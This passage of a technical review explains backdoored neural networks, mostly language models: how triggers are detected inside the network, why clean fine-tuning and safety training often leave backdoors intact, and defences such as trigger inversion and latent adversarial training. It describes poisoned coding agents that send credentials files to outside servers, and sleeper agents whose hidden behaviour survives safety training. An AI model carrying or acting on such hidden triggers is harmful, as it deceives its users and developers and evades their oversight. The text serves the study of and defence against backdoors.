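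- For ablation, they set up to ten of the best-scoring features to zero on triggered prompts and measured how far the share of continuations in the target language fell.
- For steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without the trigger and counted how many continuations switched to the target language.

The table shows the best results at layer 15, roughly the middle of the network.

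| Trigger and place | Detection (F1) | Fall after ablation (percentage points) | Switched by steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, attention | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French, MLP | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 79 | 89% |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| German, MLP | 1.00 | 4 | 0% |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 92 | 0% |

The residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs all contain features that detect the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream control the behaviour. This is plausible given the path that Kulumba and colleagues found, because by layer 15 the signal has been in the residual stream for several layers. An attention head or MLP can respond to the signal with a distinctive output, but removing that output leaves the signal in place.

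Each figure in the table is the best from four autoencoders, so figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders. But a single autoencoder produced both of the large French effects. Ablating its features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and steering with one of those features switched the model's output to French on 89% of prompts without the trigger.

Of the other three residual-stream autoencoders, two reproduced the activations so poorly that the backdoor mostly stopped working before any feature was removed, so the researchers excluded them from the ablation results. With the third, steering produced French on only 4% of prompts. The researchers had also raised the share of triggered text in the autoencoders' training data to 1%, which someone who didn't know the trigger could not do. With the models' own pretraining mixture, where the share was about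 0.02%, the largest fall after ablation at this layer was 38 points for French and 5 for German.

For German, the features could suppress the behaviour but not produce it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models are too weak in German, which made up less than 1% of their training text. That can't fully explain the result, because the model can write German if the right direction is added to its activations. A feature from an autoencoder trained on text without any triggers switched 93% of prompts to German. The features that carry the German trigger's signal may be different from those that represent German.

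Some features respond to both triggers. In the autoencoder with the large French effects, the best detector of the French trigger was also the best detector of the German one, so that feature can't determine the output language by itself. The researchers found such shared detectors in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8-billion-weight model, but in none of the ten layers they could compare in the smallest model.

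Features at the end of the network can be active alongside the behaviour without controlling it. At layer 31, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but also on much other text. Steering with features at this layer produced French on at most 3% of prompts, and ablating them did not reduce how often the model continued in French. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as signs that the model is already set to produce French.

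### A specific condition with a shared output

The Gaperon results suggest that the model detects the trigger specifically but produces the output largely through shared components. The trigger's tokens don't produce the signal when shuffled, and some features respond to the trigger but not to translation requests. Later in the computation, the signal acts through components that also produce ordinary French or German. The review model works the same way, since it has a separate weight for the trigger that acts on the same output as the content weight.

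Gradient training could plausibly produce this arrangement, because if a model can already write French, a small change that connects the trigger to this ability reduces the error on poisoned examples. Learning a second way to write French would take much more training. Hayase and Oh's results also suggest that backdoors build on what the network has already learned. The Gaperon studies do not test this directly, because their models learned French and the triggers during the same pretraining.

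The arrangement also explains how the language probes could fail where the sleeper-agent probes succeeded. The autoencoders' high detection scores show that a simple direction can reveal the trigger's signal in Gaperon's residual stream. Kulumba and colleagues' probes tested for French, but the signal in the middle layers does not resemble ordinary French text.

### Fine-tuned and harmful backdoors

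The Gaperon models learned their backdoors in pretraining. The triggers are fixed phrases, and the target behaviour is a harmless skill. Many other backdoors come from fine-tuning and make a model do something harmful.

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to write toxic text after a trigger. In a version with 355 million weights, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its average on prompts without the trigger. Replacing the MLP's output in the second, third or fourth layer cut the attack success rate from 29% to between 13% and 19%. Replacing the attention heads' output in those layers cut it only to 25% or 26%. Replacing the output of components after the eighth layer had little effect.

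This seems to conflict with the importance of early attention heads and the final MLP in Gaperon. But if many heads across several layers contribute to the behaviour, replacing those in one layer may have little effect. The low success rate also makes this backdoor a weak comparison. The researchers also tried activation patching in tiny models with 338,000 weights, but it disrupted the models too much to give a clear result.

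These tiny models provide some support for the Gaperon picture. They learned sequences of positive, negative and neutral words, in which one positive word triggered negative ones. After the first layer, the activations for the trigger word formed a separate group from those for other positive words. The backdoor needed attention heads, but Lamparth and Reuel found that it could use them exactly as they were before the poisoned fine-tuning.

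In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined stronger backdoors in two chatbots with about 8 billion weights each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned the chatbots so that a trigger made them refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or misclassify news articles. They then added a switch to every unit (a single output of a weight matrix) and trained the switches to remove the backdoor while turning off as few units as possible. Training the switches required examples with the trigger.

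For harmful compliance in Llama, turning off 0.13% of the units reduced the attack success rate from 90.6% to 5.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.4% to 67.9%. For the refusal backdoor, turning off 0.42% of the units reduced the success rate from 100% to zero on the kind of prompts used in training.

One result from Yu and colleagues suggests that the backdoor shares units with the model's normal abilities, although they conclude that the two are separate. They also searched for a set of units that could produce the refusal backdoor on its own, and the set they found contained about 1.7% of the units in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. According to their figures, the repaired model also kept almost all of these units, even though the search penalised such overlap. The units that the backdoor needs but the repaired model can do without are therefore only a small part of what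 produces the behaviour, and the rest seem to be shared, as in Gaperon.

These fine-tuned backdoors may look more concentrated than Gaperon's partly because the studies used different methods. Yu and colleagues searched for the best combination of units and turned off many together, whereas Kulumba and colleagues patched heads one at a time. However, *Backdoor Collapse* reports that even a single head in certain critical layers of a backdoored model can have a large effect. The researchers made the head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, so it could no longer pick out the trigger.

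Other studies find unusual attention in particular heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, a small set of heads concentrated their attention on the trigger's tokens, but only when the trigger was present. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that certain heads attend to nearly the same tokens as one another when the text contains the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues report that Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention differed mainly in later layers, but object that such a comparison does not separate the trigger's mechanism from the other changes that poisoning makes.

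It is still unclear whether harmful backdoors reuse a model's existing components in the same way. Antoun and colleagues suggest that such a trigger might redirect an ability that safety training normally suppresses, such as answering a dangerous question. Researchers could test this by comparing the components a model uses when a trigger makes it comply with a harmful request to those it uses when it complies for another reason. Yu and colleagues' experiment on harmful compliance did not include this comparison.

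The early stage may also differ when the trigger has no fixed words for attention heads to gather. Yu and colleagues used a poetic style as the trigger for their misclassification backdoor. Turning off the units they found left the backdoor with a success rate of 30.1% in Llama on articles from a different news source, but 6.6% in Qwen, so it is unclear whether such triggers are generally harder to isolate.

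## Why training on clean data often leaves the backdoor in place

A developer who downloads a backdoored model usually trains it further, for instance to make it safer or better at a task. If the new examples never contain the trigger, training on them can't directly correct the model's response to it.

In the review model, training ended at w = 1 and v = 2, so an unfavourable review with the odd word gets −1 + 2 = 1. Clean reviews have t = 0, so the gradient on v is zero and training on them leaves v at 2, however long it continues.

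Training on clean data can still weaken the backdoor by raising w, because the output on the triggered review is 2 − w. Suppose the developer's new clean reviews use a wider rating scale. If their targets are +1.5 and −1.5, w rises to 1.5 and the triggered review gets 0.5, which still counts as favourable. If the targets are +3 and −3, w rises to 3, the triggered review gets −1 and the backdoor fails. The odd word still adds 2 to the output, but that is no longer enough to change the sign. If the developer then trained on the original scale again, w would return to 1 and the backdoor would work again.

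Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Clean reviews keep w close to 1 but don't raise v. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.01, v loses a thousandth of its value per step. It falls from 2 to 1, where the backdoor stops working, after about 700 steps. Training without weight decay shrinks v at the same average rate if the trigger bit in clean reviews fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1. However, developers train large models at much lower learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.00005 and the same decay setting, 3,000 steps would shrink a weight by only 0.15%.

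### The effect of one clean training step

In a large network, the same weight may affect both clean and triggered outputs, so a more general rule is needed. Let the backdoor loss be the loss on triggered inputs when the desired output is the target behaviour. It is low when the backdoor works well. Let G_bd be the gradient of this loss and G_cl the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one clean training step,

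change in backdoor loss ≈ −learning rate × (G_bd · G_cl)

The inner product in brackets works like the gradient kernel, except that it uses gradients of the loss. Clean training weakens the backdoor if this product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive, even though no clean example contains the trigger.

In the review model with unchanged clean data, every product in the sum is zero. An inner product can also be zero in a network where clean and triggered inputs share many weights, because positive and negative products can cancel. A backdoor could therefore share most of its weights with ordinary behaviour and still survive training on clean data.

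The rule holds only for small steps. When the review model starts training towards targets of +1.5 and −1.5, its error on the triggered review is zero, so G_bd is zero and the predicted change is zero. But a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 1.05 and the backdoor loss to 0.00125. On the second step, multiplying the errors by c and t gives a G_bd of (0.05, −0.05) and a G_cl of (−0.45, 0). Their inner product is −0.0225, so the predicted rise in backdoor loss is 0.00225, but the actual rise is about 0.0033. The predicted direction is correct here, but the predicted size is too small because the gradients change during the step.

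The inner product of the clean and poisoned gradients is likely to be negative when clean training begins, because training on a mixture of both kinds of example settles where the two gradients cancel. Unless both are zero, they must point in opposite directions. When the developer then trains on clean examples alone, the poisoned gradient no longer balances the clean one, and following the clean gradient raises the backdoor loss. This argument assumes that the earlier training had fully settled and that the new clean data resemble the old.

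### Coding agents after two stages of clean training

Zhan and colleagues measured this erosion in coding agents built from three Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the target behaviour was a command that sends a credentials file to an outside server. The researchers planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, each showing the same situation with and without the trigger.

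They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might. The first stage was 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The examples were 5,000 records of solved programming tasks that the researchers had not used to plant the backdoor. The second stage was 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes the better attempts more likely. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 triggered situations.

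| Model size | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor. Reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left and caused no false triggering. In a separate test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the largest model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 cases that could be chance.

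Reinforcement learning may have changed the models too little in this experiment because it used a hundredth of the learning rate, a twentieth of the steps and no weight decay, so it isn't necessarily the gentler method. But Zhan and colleagues report a similar result from *Malice in Agentland* (2025), where reinforcement learning improved agents at their tasks and left the backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged.

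The largest model also became worse at benchmark tasks, solving 101 of 300 before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. The poison may not have caused this loss, since clean fine-tuning didn't reverse it, but the result shows that training with a narrow backdoor can have broad side effects.

Zhan and colleagues link a backdoor's survival to two properties of the model before clean training. One is the backdoor's strength, which rises as the backdoor loss falls. Two models with the same success rate can differ in strength. For example, both may show the target behaviour every time, though one gives it a probability of 99% and the other 99.999%. This could be why Souly and colleagues found that the success rate right after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor lasts. The other property is gradient compatibility, the component of the clean gradient along the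 backdoor gradient. It has the same sign as the inner product in the formula.

The researchers compared variants of one backdoored model, varying either the backdoor's strength or its compatibility while keeping the other roughly constant. After supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate was 23% in the weakest variants and up to 95% in the strongest. Success also tended to rise with compatibility, though less regularly. The researchers could separate the two properties only approximately, so it is unclear how much each contributes by itself.

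The three models in the table all had negative compatibility, so the formula correctly predicts that clean training would weaken their backdoors. The 7-billion-weight model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and it also kept more of its backdoor than the other two. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and compatibility describes only the first of thousands of training steps.

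### Dormant neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) gives an older explanation for why clean training leaves some weights unchanged. The paper studied image and speech networks whose neurons, the units within each layer, output zero unless their weighted inputs sum to more than zero. Suppose a neuron outputs zero on every clean input but is active when the trigger is present. On clean data, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the network's output, and its outgoing weights are multiplied by zero. Both sets of weights therefore have zero gradient on clean data, just as v does in the review model.

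Liu and colleagues reproduced earlier backdoor attacks on face, speech and road-sign recognition. In the face network, some neurons in a late layer responded to triggered images but were almost inactive on clean ones. This suggested pruning as a remedy. The developer runs the network on clean inputs, records each neuron's average activity, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs falls too far.

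Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The developer first removes neurons that are inactive on all inputs, which changes nothing. Next, the developer removes neurons that respond mainly to the trigger, and the backdoor's success rate drops. Finally, the developer starts removing neurons needed for the ordinary task. In the three networks, the success rate dropped only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in the pruned layer were gone. By the time clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%, the success rate was 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for road signs.

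Fine-pruning adds clean fine-tuning afterwards, which also repairs some of the lost accuracy. The table compares the attack success rates.

| Network | No defence | Clean fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Road signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The attack success rate on road signs is harder to reduce, because any wrong label on a triggered sign counted as a success.

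The road-sign result fits the dormant-neuron account well, since clean fine-tuning alone barely weakened the backdoor. The face result does not fit it well, because clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely even though the neurons that respond to the trigger were plainly visible in that network. Perhaps those neurons were nearly but not completely silent on clean images, or perhaps training changed other weights that the backdoor needed, as can happen with w in the review model.

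A backdoor doesn't need dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues also trained networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Pruning failed on these networks; in the face network, for example, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor's success rate dropped. If backdoors survive clean fine-tuning because clean inputs produce little gradient on the neurons involved, fine-tuning should work better when the neurons are shared. It did for road signs, where the success rate fell from 89.9% to 41.9%. For speech it fell from 78% to 52%, a slightly smaller drop than in the speech network with separate neurons.

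Liu and colleagues caution that they tested only one type of network. In language models, evidence from Gaperon and from Yu and colleagues suggests that triggers act partly through components that are also active on ordinary text. Clean data produce gradients on these shared components, but clean training may preserve what they do because the model's ordinary outputs depend on them. The part of the backdoor that recognises the trigger could still be nearly dormant on clean data. If so, the two parts survive for different reasons, and clean data that substantially change the shared components could disable the backdoor without affecting the part that recognises the trigger.

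### Regions of low backdoor loss

Clean fine-tuning may also fail because it moves the weights too little. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) treats the clean loss and the backdoor loss as landscapes, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. A backdoored model starts where both losses are low. Clean fine-tuning is aimed only at lowering the clean loss, and it can often do this without moving the weights out of the region where the backdoor loss is low.

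To test this, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned image networks with four different backdoors, using all the clean training data. They then drew a straight line through the starting weights and the fine-tuned weights, and measured both losses along it:

weights at t = starting weights + t × (fine-tuned weights − starting weights)

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily, while the backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four attacks. Fine-tuning did weaken the fourth, the simple *BadNets* attack. Further along the line, beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate dropped, but the clean loss hardly changed.

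The review model behaves similarly when clean training raises w from 1 to 1.5. At t = 1, the triggered review gets 0.5, so the backdoor works. At t = 2, w is 2 and the triggered review gets 0, so the backdoor is about to fail. The clean loss is higher at t = 2 than at t = 1, but no higher than at the start.

Wei and colleagues explain the slow rise by assuming that the starting weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss. The gradient there is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no change, and the curvature of the loss determines what happens. If d is the total change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the backdoor loss rises by about

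½ × dᵀHd

Doubling the distance along the same line therefore quadruples the rise in loss. In the review model, the backdoor loss is ½(w − 1)² when v stays at 2. Moving w from 1 to 1.5 raises the loss from 0 to 0.125. Moving it four times as far, to 3, raises the loss to 2, which is sixteen times as much.

Moving the weights further doesn't always raise the backdoor loss, however. If w and v both increase by the same amount, the output on the triggered unfavourable review stays at 1. Training on poisoned data also minimises the combined loss, so the backdoor loss alone may not be at a minimum. The measurements along the line are therefore stronger evidence than the derivation, though they cover only one type of network and the direction that fine-tuning took.

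### Learning rate and length of training

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) got a quite different result with the same type of image network in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*. They trained four backdoored networks for 100 epochs on clean images amounting to about 1% of the original training set, with a learning rate of 0.01. The attack success rate fell from 100% to below 5% in all four, but clean accuracy also fell by 4 to 7 percentage points, which suggests that the weights changed a lot. Both studies' results may therefore be consistent with removal requiring a large enough change to the weights, although the studies tested mostly different attacks.

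Karim and colleagues argue that learning two tasks at once leaves a backdoored network in a sharp minimum, where the clean loss rises steeply if the weights change slightly. Their measure of sharpness, the largest curvature of the clean loss, was between 564 and 716 in the backdoored networks and between 2 and 5 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed the sharpness and the backdoor together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

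When Karim and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer with ordinary gradient steps, the success rate stayed between 94% and 98%. Their own method also changed only the last layer, but it adjusted each step to the curvature of the loss and reduced the success rate to below 3%. They argue that ordinary gradient steps rarely escape a sharp minimum when so few weights can change. Another possible reason follows from the dormant-neuron account. The earlier layers still detect the trigger, and clean images may produce only tiny gradients on the last-layer weights that use this signal. Ordinary steps would then barely change those weights, whereas adjusting for curvature can turn a tiny gradient into a larger step.

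Longer training doesn't always help. Zhan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight agent for another 3,100 steps on the same clean data, and the success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then trained a copy saved near the end of that run on either the old data or records of programming tasks that the model had never seen. The success rate was 16% after 800 steps on the old data and 2% after 3,100 steps on the new data.

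The gradient formula suggests why new data might matter. Once a model fits its clean examples well, its errors on them are small, so the clean gradient is small too and the weights hardly move. New examples bring new errors, which make the gradient larger. But the comparison between the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, because the runs also differed in length, and the new records came from failed attempts at the tasks while the old ones came from successful attempts.

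A model can also improve at its ordinary task while keeping its backdoor. In *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2024) studied networks that plan a robot's route across a map. A small mark on the map made the planner send the robot through certain places. After fine-tuning on clean maps, the planners produced slightly shorter routes on clean maps but still sent the robot through those places on 85% to 92% of marked maps. Xiong and Jagannathan mention orthogonal representations of clean and triggered inputs as a possible reason but leave the cause open.

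### Safety training and poison from pretraining

A backdoor planted in a chatbot during pretraining has to survive several later stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether such backdoors survive in language models with 604 million to 7 billion weights. They trained the models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

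Two of the three backdoors survived all the later training. One still made the models write gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. The other made the models repeat their prompt, which could reveal private instructions. The third, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety.

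The difference is plausibly due to how much the later training had to change the model. A pretrained model already writes sensible text when the trigger is absent, so clean conversations produce little gradient against gibberish. But the model doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, so safety training has to change that behaviour a lot. The poisoned examples and the safety training also drew on the same collection of harmful requests, so the change probably carried over easily to requests with the trigger. In the review model, this corresponds to new clean data that push w from 1 to 3.

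The trigger for harmful compliance still had some effect. When it was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, unlike unpoisoned models. Safety training may have overridden the target behaviour without removing the response to the trigger. Or the models may never have learned to comply properly, which is hard to rule out because this backdoor was difficult to measure before the models could hold a conversation.

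Safety training also disabled harmful-compliance backdoors that researchers planted later, during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on a mixture that included 4,500 harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those requests produced a backdoor that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Clean DPO then reduced the success rate to nearly zero in every model, as did PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model scores the answers.

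DPO pushes these models towards refusal even though they already refused harmful requests without the trigger. Its loss depends on how far the model has moved from its own starting point, so at the first step the loss is the same on every pair, whether or not the model already assigns a higher probability to the better answer. The resulting clean gradient could be enough to outweigh the trigger.

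Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean safety training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that poisoning both fine-tuning and the later stage produced a stronger backdoor than poisoning either alone. However, the backdoor was still intact when the second round of poisoning began, so these experiments don't show what remains after clean training. In a more direct test, they placed clean DPO between two poisoned stages. The later poison could not reactivate the original backdoor, which suggests that DPO had removed much of it, at least in the one model they tested.

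Souly and colleagues likewise found that supervised training meant to imitate a developer's safety stage brought the backdoor's success rate in Pythia models back to almost 0%. The sleeper agents seem to be the main counterexample. According to Zhan and colleagues, the sleeper agents' backdoor for writing insecure code stayed active under PPO safety training. That training rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, so it may have had little effect on how the model writes code. The backdoor may also have been unusually strong because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the sleeper agents learned it from a large amount of poisoned fine-tuning data.

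When a model learns a backdoor may therefore matter less than how directly later training affects the target behaviour. Backdoors for harmful compliance failed after safety training whether the poison came in pretraining or fine-tuning, while the gibberish backdoor planted in pretraining survived later training. But none of these experiments planted the same backdoor at both stages and then applied the same clean training, so the effect of timing remains uncertain.

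## What happens when training is aimed at the backdoor itself

Clean training often leaves a backdoor in place because clean data never contain the trigger. A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to train against it directly, and the method depends on what they know. The easiest case is when they know the trigger, but more often they have to search for it or know only what kind of behaviour to prevent.

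### When the developer knows the trigger

The simplest remedy is to reverse the poisoning by adding triggered examples with normal answers. In the review model, the backdoor is complete at w = 1 and v = 2, so an unfavourable review with the odd word gets 1. If the developer trains on this review with its correct target of −1, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers v to 1.8 and raises w to 1.2.

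Training on this example alone ends at w = 2 and v = 1. The model then scores the triggered review correctly, but it scores clean reviews at 2 and −2, and a favourable review containing the odd word at 3. If the training also includes clean reviews, w returns to 1 and v falls to 0, which removes the backdoor completely.

This kind of training also works on image networks. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-18 networks on triggered CIFAR-10 images with the correct labels. Averaged over four attacks, the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 1.3%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94.6% to 93.5%.

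However, a network with several layers can stop responding to the known trigger without losing the rest of the backdoor. Suppose the review model computes a hidden activation h = a·s + b·r, where s marks the odd word and r marks another unusual word that appeared in no training example. The output is w·c + v·h. If a = b = 1 and v = 2, either word makes the model label an unfavourable review as favourable.

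The developer now trains on correctly rated reviews that contain the first word, while clean reviews keep w at 1. The error on the reviews with the first word is a·v, so training stops when a·v reaches 0. With small steps, v² − a² stays constant, so a falls to 0 but v falls only to about 1.73. The first word no longer has any effect, but an unfavourable review with the second word still gets −1 + 1.73 = 0.73.

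Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that something similar happens in image networks. They fine-tuned backdoored networks on triggered images with the correct labels, which brought the original trigger's success rate close to chance for most of the attacks they tested. But they could often still find other small changes to an image that produced the target label.

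The researchers think these changes use the same internal route as the trigger. To estimate that route, they took the direction from the average activations on clean images to the average on triggered ones. In one network, moving the activations of clean images in this direction raised the probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%.

This is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than it may appear. Designed changes can also fool networks that have no backdoor, and the researchers designed theirs separately for each image and network. Their search also explicitly rewarded activations that lay along the backdoor direction, so it is unsurprising that they found such activations. The substitute patches that Sun and colleagues found are more convincing evidence, because they worked on new images and caused few errors in clean classifiers.

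### Searching for an unknown trigger

A developer who doesn't have the trigger can try to reconstruct it, which researchers call trigger inversion. The best-known method for image classifiers, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest patch that makes a network give one label to many different images. It describes the patch by a pattern p and a mask m, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

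altered image = (1 − m) × original image + m × p

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For each label y, the developer searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

average loss on the altered images, with y as the desired label + λ × sum of the mask's entries

The first term is low when the patch makes the model label most images as y. The second is low when the patch is small, and λ sets the balance between them. The developer repeats the search for every label and looks for a label that needs an unusually small patch.

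The review model shows why a backdoor stands out. In a clean model, turning every unfavourable review favourable requires raising the content c by more than 1. With the backdoor, raising the trigger bit by just over 0.5 is enough. Turning every favourable review unfavourable still requires changing c by more than 1, so the two labels now differ in how much the input must change to reach them.

Once the developer has a likely trigger, they add it to clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the network on them. But the search returns the smallest pattern that produces the behaviour, which may not be the planted one, so this training can miss part of the real trigger.

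The method also assumes that the trigger is small. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) therefore trains against the recovered trigger only if its mask is compact. If the mask covers much of the image, the paper fine-tunes on clean data instead, because image-wide triggers overlap heavily with features found in clean images.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) moves the search into the network's activations. For each label, the researchers look for the smallest change in activations that sends any clean image to that label. They then fine-tune the network against the change for the label that stands out. The method assumes that only one label will stand out, so it could fail on a network with several target labels.

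Dunnett and colleagues compared sixteen ways of removing backdoors from image classifiers, testing them against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. Most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones, and results varied a lot between settings.

Searching for a trigger is much harder in text than in images. A gradient can guide the search in an image because pixels can change by tiny amounts, whereas a token can only be swapped for another token. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁵⁴ possible twelve-token triggers, and the developer usually doesn't know the trigger's length or position.

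A second difficulty is that a language model's behaviour is open-ended. A developer can check an image classifier with ten labels by running ten searches, one per label, but nobody can list every output a language model might have learned to produce. The developer has to guess the target behaviour before searching for an input that causes it.

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how much the missing details matter. They backdoored Llama-2-7b-Chat so that it complied with 83% of harmful requests that ended in a twelve-token trigger. They then searched for a string that made the model comply with many requests, and trained it to refuse when that string was present. When the string had the right length and position, this cut compliance with triggered requests to 3%, but it took 22.7 hours on eight H100 processors.

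When the search was for a string of only three tokens, the success rate was still 55%. In another model, the trigger came at the start of the prompt but the search covered only the end, and searching for a twelve-token string reduced the success rate only from 77% to 72%.

### Training on prompts that bring out the behaviour

Developers often know what a model shouldn't do without knowing what would make it do so. In adversarial training, they look for prompts that produce bad answers and train the model to answer those prompts well. This is the same as the direct remedy if they find the real trigger, but its effect on the backdoor is less certain if they find only prompts that come close to the trigger.

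In the earlier version of the review model whose trigger is two odd words together, the joint weight and the two single-word weights are each 2/3, so an unfavourable review with one odd word is rated −1/3 instead of −1. The developer notices this error and trains the model on correctly rated reviews that contain only one of the odd words. The two single-word weights fall to 0, but the joint weight doesn't change, because none of these reviews contains both words. An unfavourable review with both words is now rated −1 + 2/3 = −1/3, so the backdoor fails.

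If the joint weight instead starts at 1.5 and the single-word weights at 0.25, the same training again removes the single-word weights, but the full trigger still gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The backdoor still works, and the model now correctly rates every review with only one odd word. A developer who tested only near-misses would conclude that the training had succeeded.

Training on near-misses therefore removes only the part of the response that they share with the real trigger. The backdoor survives if the part that only the real trigger produces is large enough.

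According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the sleeper agents' hidden behaviour could also survive training aimed at the backdoor itself. This training may have made the models better at recognising the trigger without removing their response to it.

Tests on other models only partly support this. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) examines five language models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model gives harmful answers when its prompt contains a certain keyword. The study used DPO to train the models to prefer harmless answers, and a separate model to score how safe their answers were.

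DPO on ordinary prompts raised the scores on triggered prompts for some of the five backdoors, but the average answer remained harmful for all of them. The researchers report that DPO embedded one backdoor more firmly. They also tried adding approximate triggers, which a team of testers had reconstructed without knowing the real ones. This raised the score from −8.7 to −4.2 for one backdoor and from −1.3 to 0.6 for another, but made almost no difference to the other three.

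On this measure, then, near-misses helped in some cases and did not clearly harm in any. The study doesn't report whether the training made the models better at telling the real trigger from similar ones.

The failure of ordinary DPO conflicts with Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, where clean DPO almost eliminated harmful-compliance backdoors. The backdoors in the five models may have been stronger because the models' makers planted them through a whole stage of reinforcement learning. How a backdoor was planted also matters in coding agents. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoor in their 7-billion-weight agent specifically to persist before giving the agent further training. This backdoor succeeded 76% of the time after reinforcement learning and 74% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 20% for the original backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning.

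*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* likewise reports that when developers fine-tune backdoored agents, the results range from erasing the backdoor to leaving it fully intact.

### Training against perturbed activations

If no one can find the trigger, the developer can imitate its effect inside the model. Any trigger has to change the model's activations to change the output. Latent adversarial training searches directly for harmful changes to the activations and trains the model to behave well despite them.

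Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. Training then solves

minimise over the weights: the sum, over training examples, of the maximum over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

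where the perturbation δ can't be larger than a limit ε. Each round has two steps. The developer first holds the weights fixed and uses gradients to find the perturbation that raises the loss most for each example. The developer then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that δ changes the input.

The review model shows how this can work without a trigger. Treat c and t as its activations, and use only clean reviews. The largest error that a perturbation of size ε can cause is

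|w − 1| + ε × √(w² + v²)

Any nonzero trigger weight makes this error larger, so training pushes v to 0. This happens even though t is 0 in every example, because the perturbation varies the input along the trigger direction. If ε is below 1, the best content weight is still 1, so the model keeps its ordinary ability. If ε is above 1, the best content weight is 0 and the model gives every review the same rating.

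In a large network, the search explores many directions and may not find the one the trigger uses. It can also find activations that no real input produces, and training against those may reduce the model's performance without making it safer.

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained them on clean data with random, input or latent perturbations. For text, the input perturbations changed the numbers that represent the tokens, not the tokens themselves. They compared the methods by how much each increased resistance to the triggers for a given effect on clean performance.

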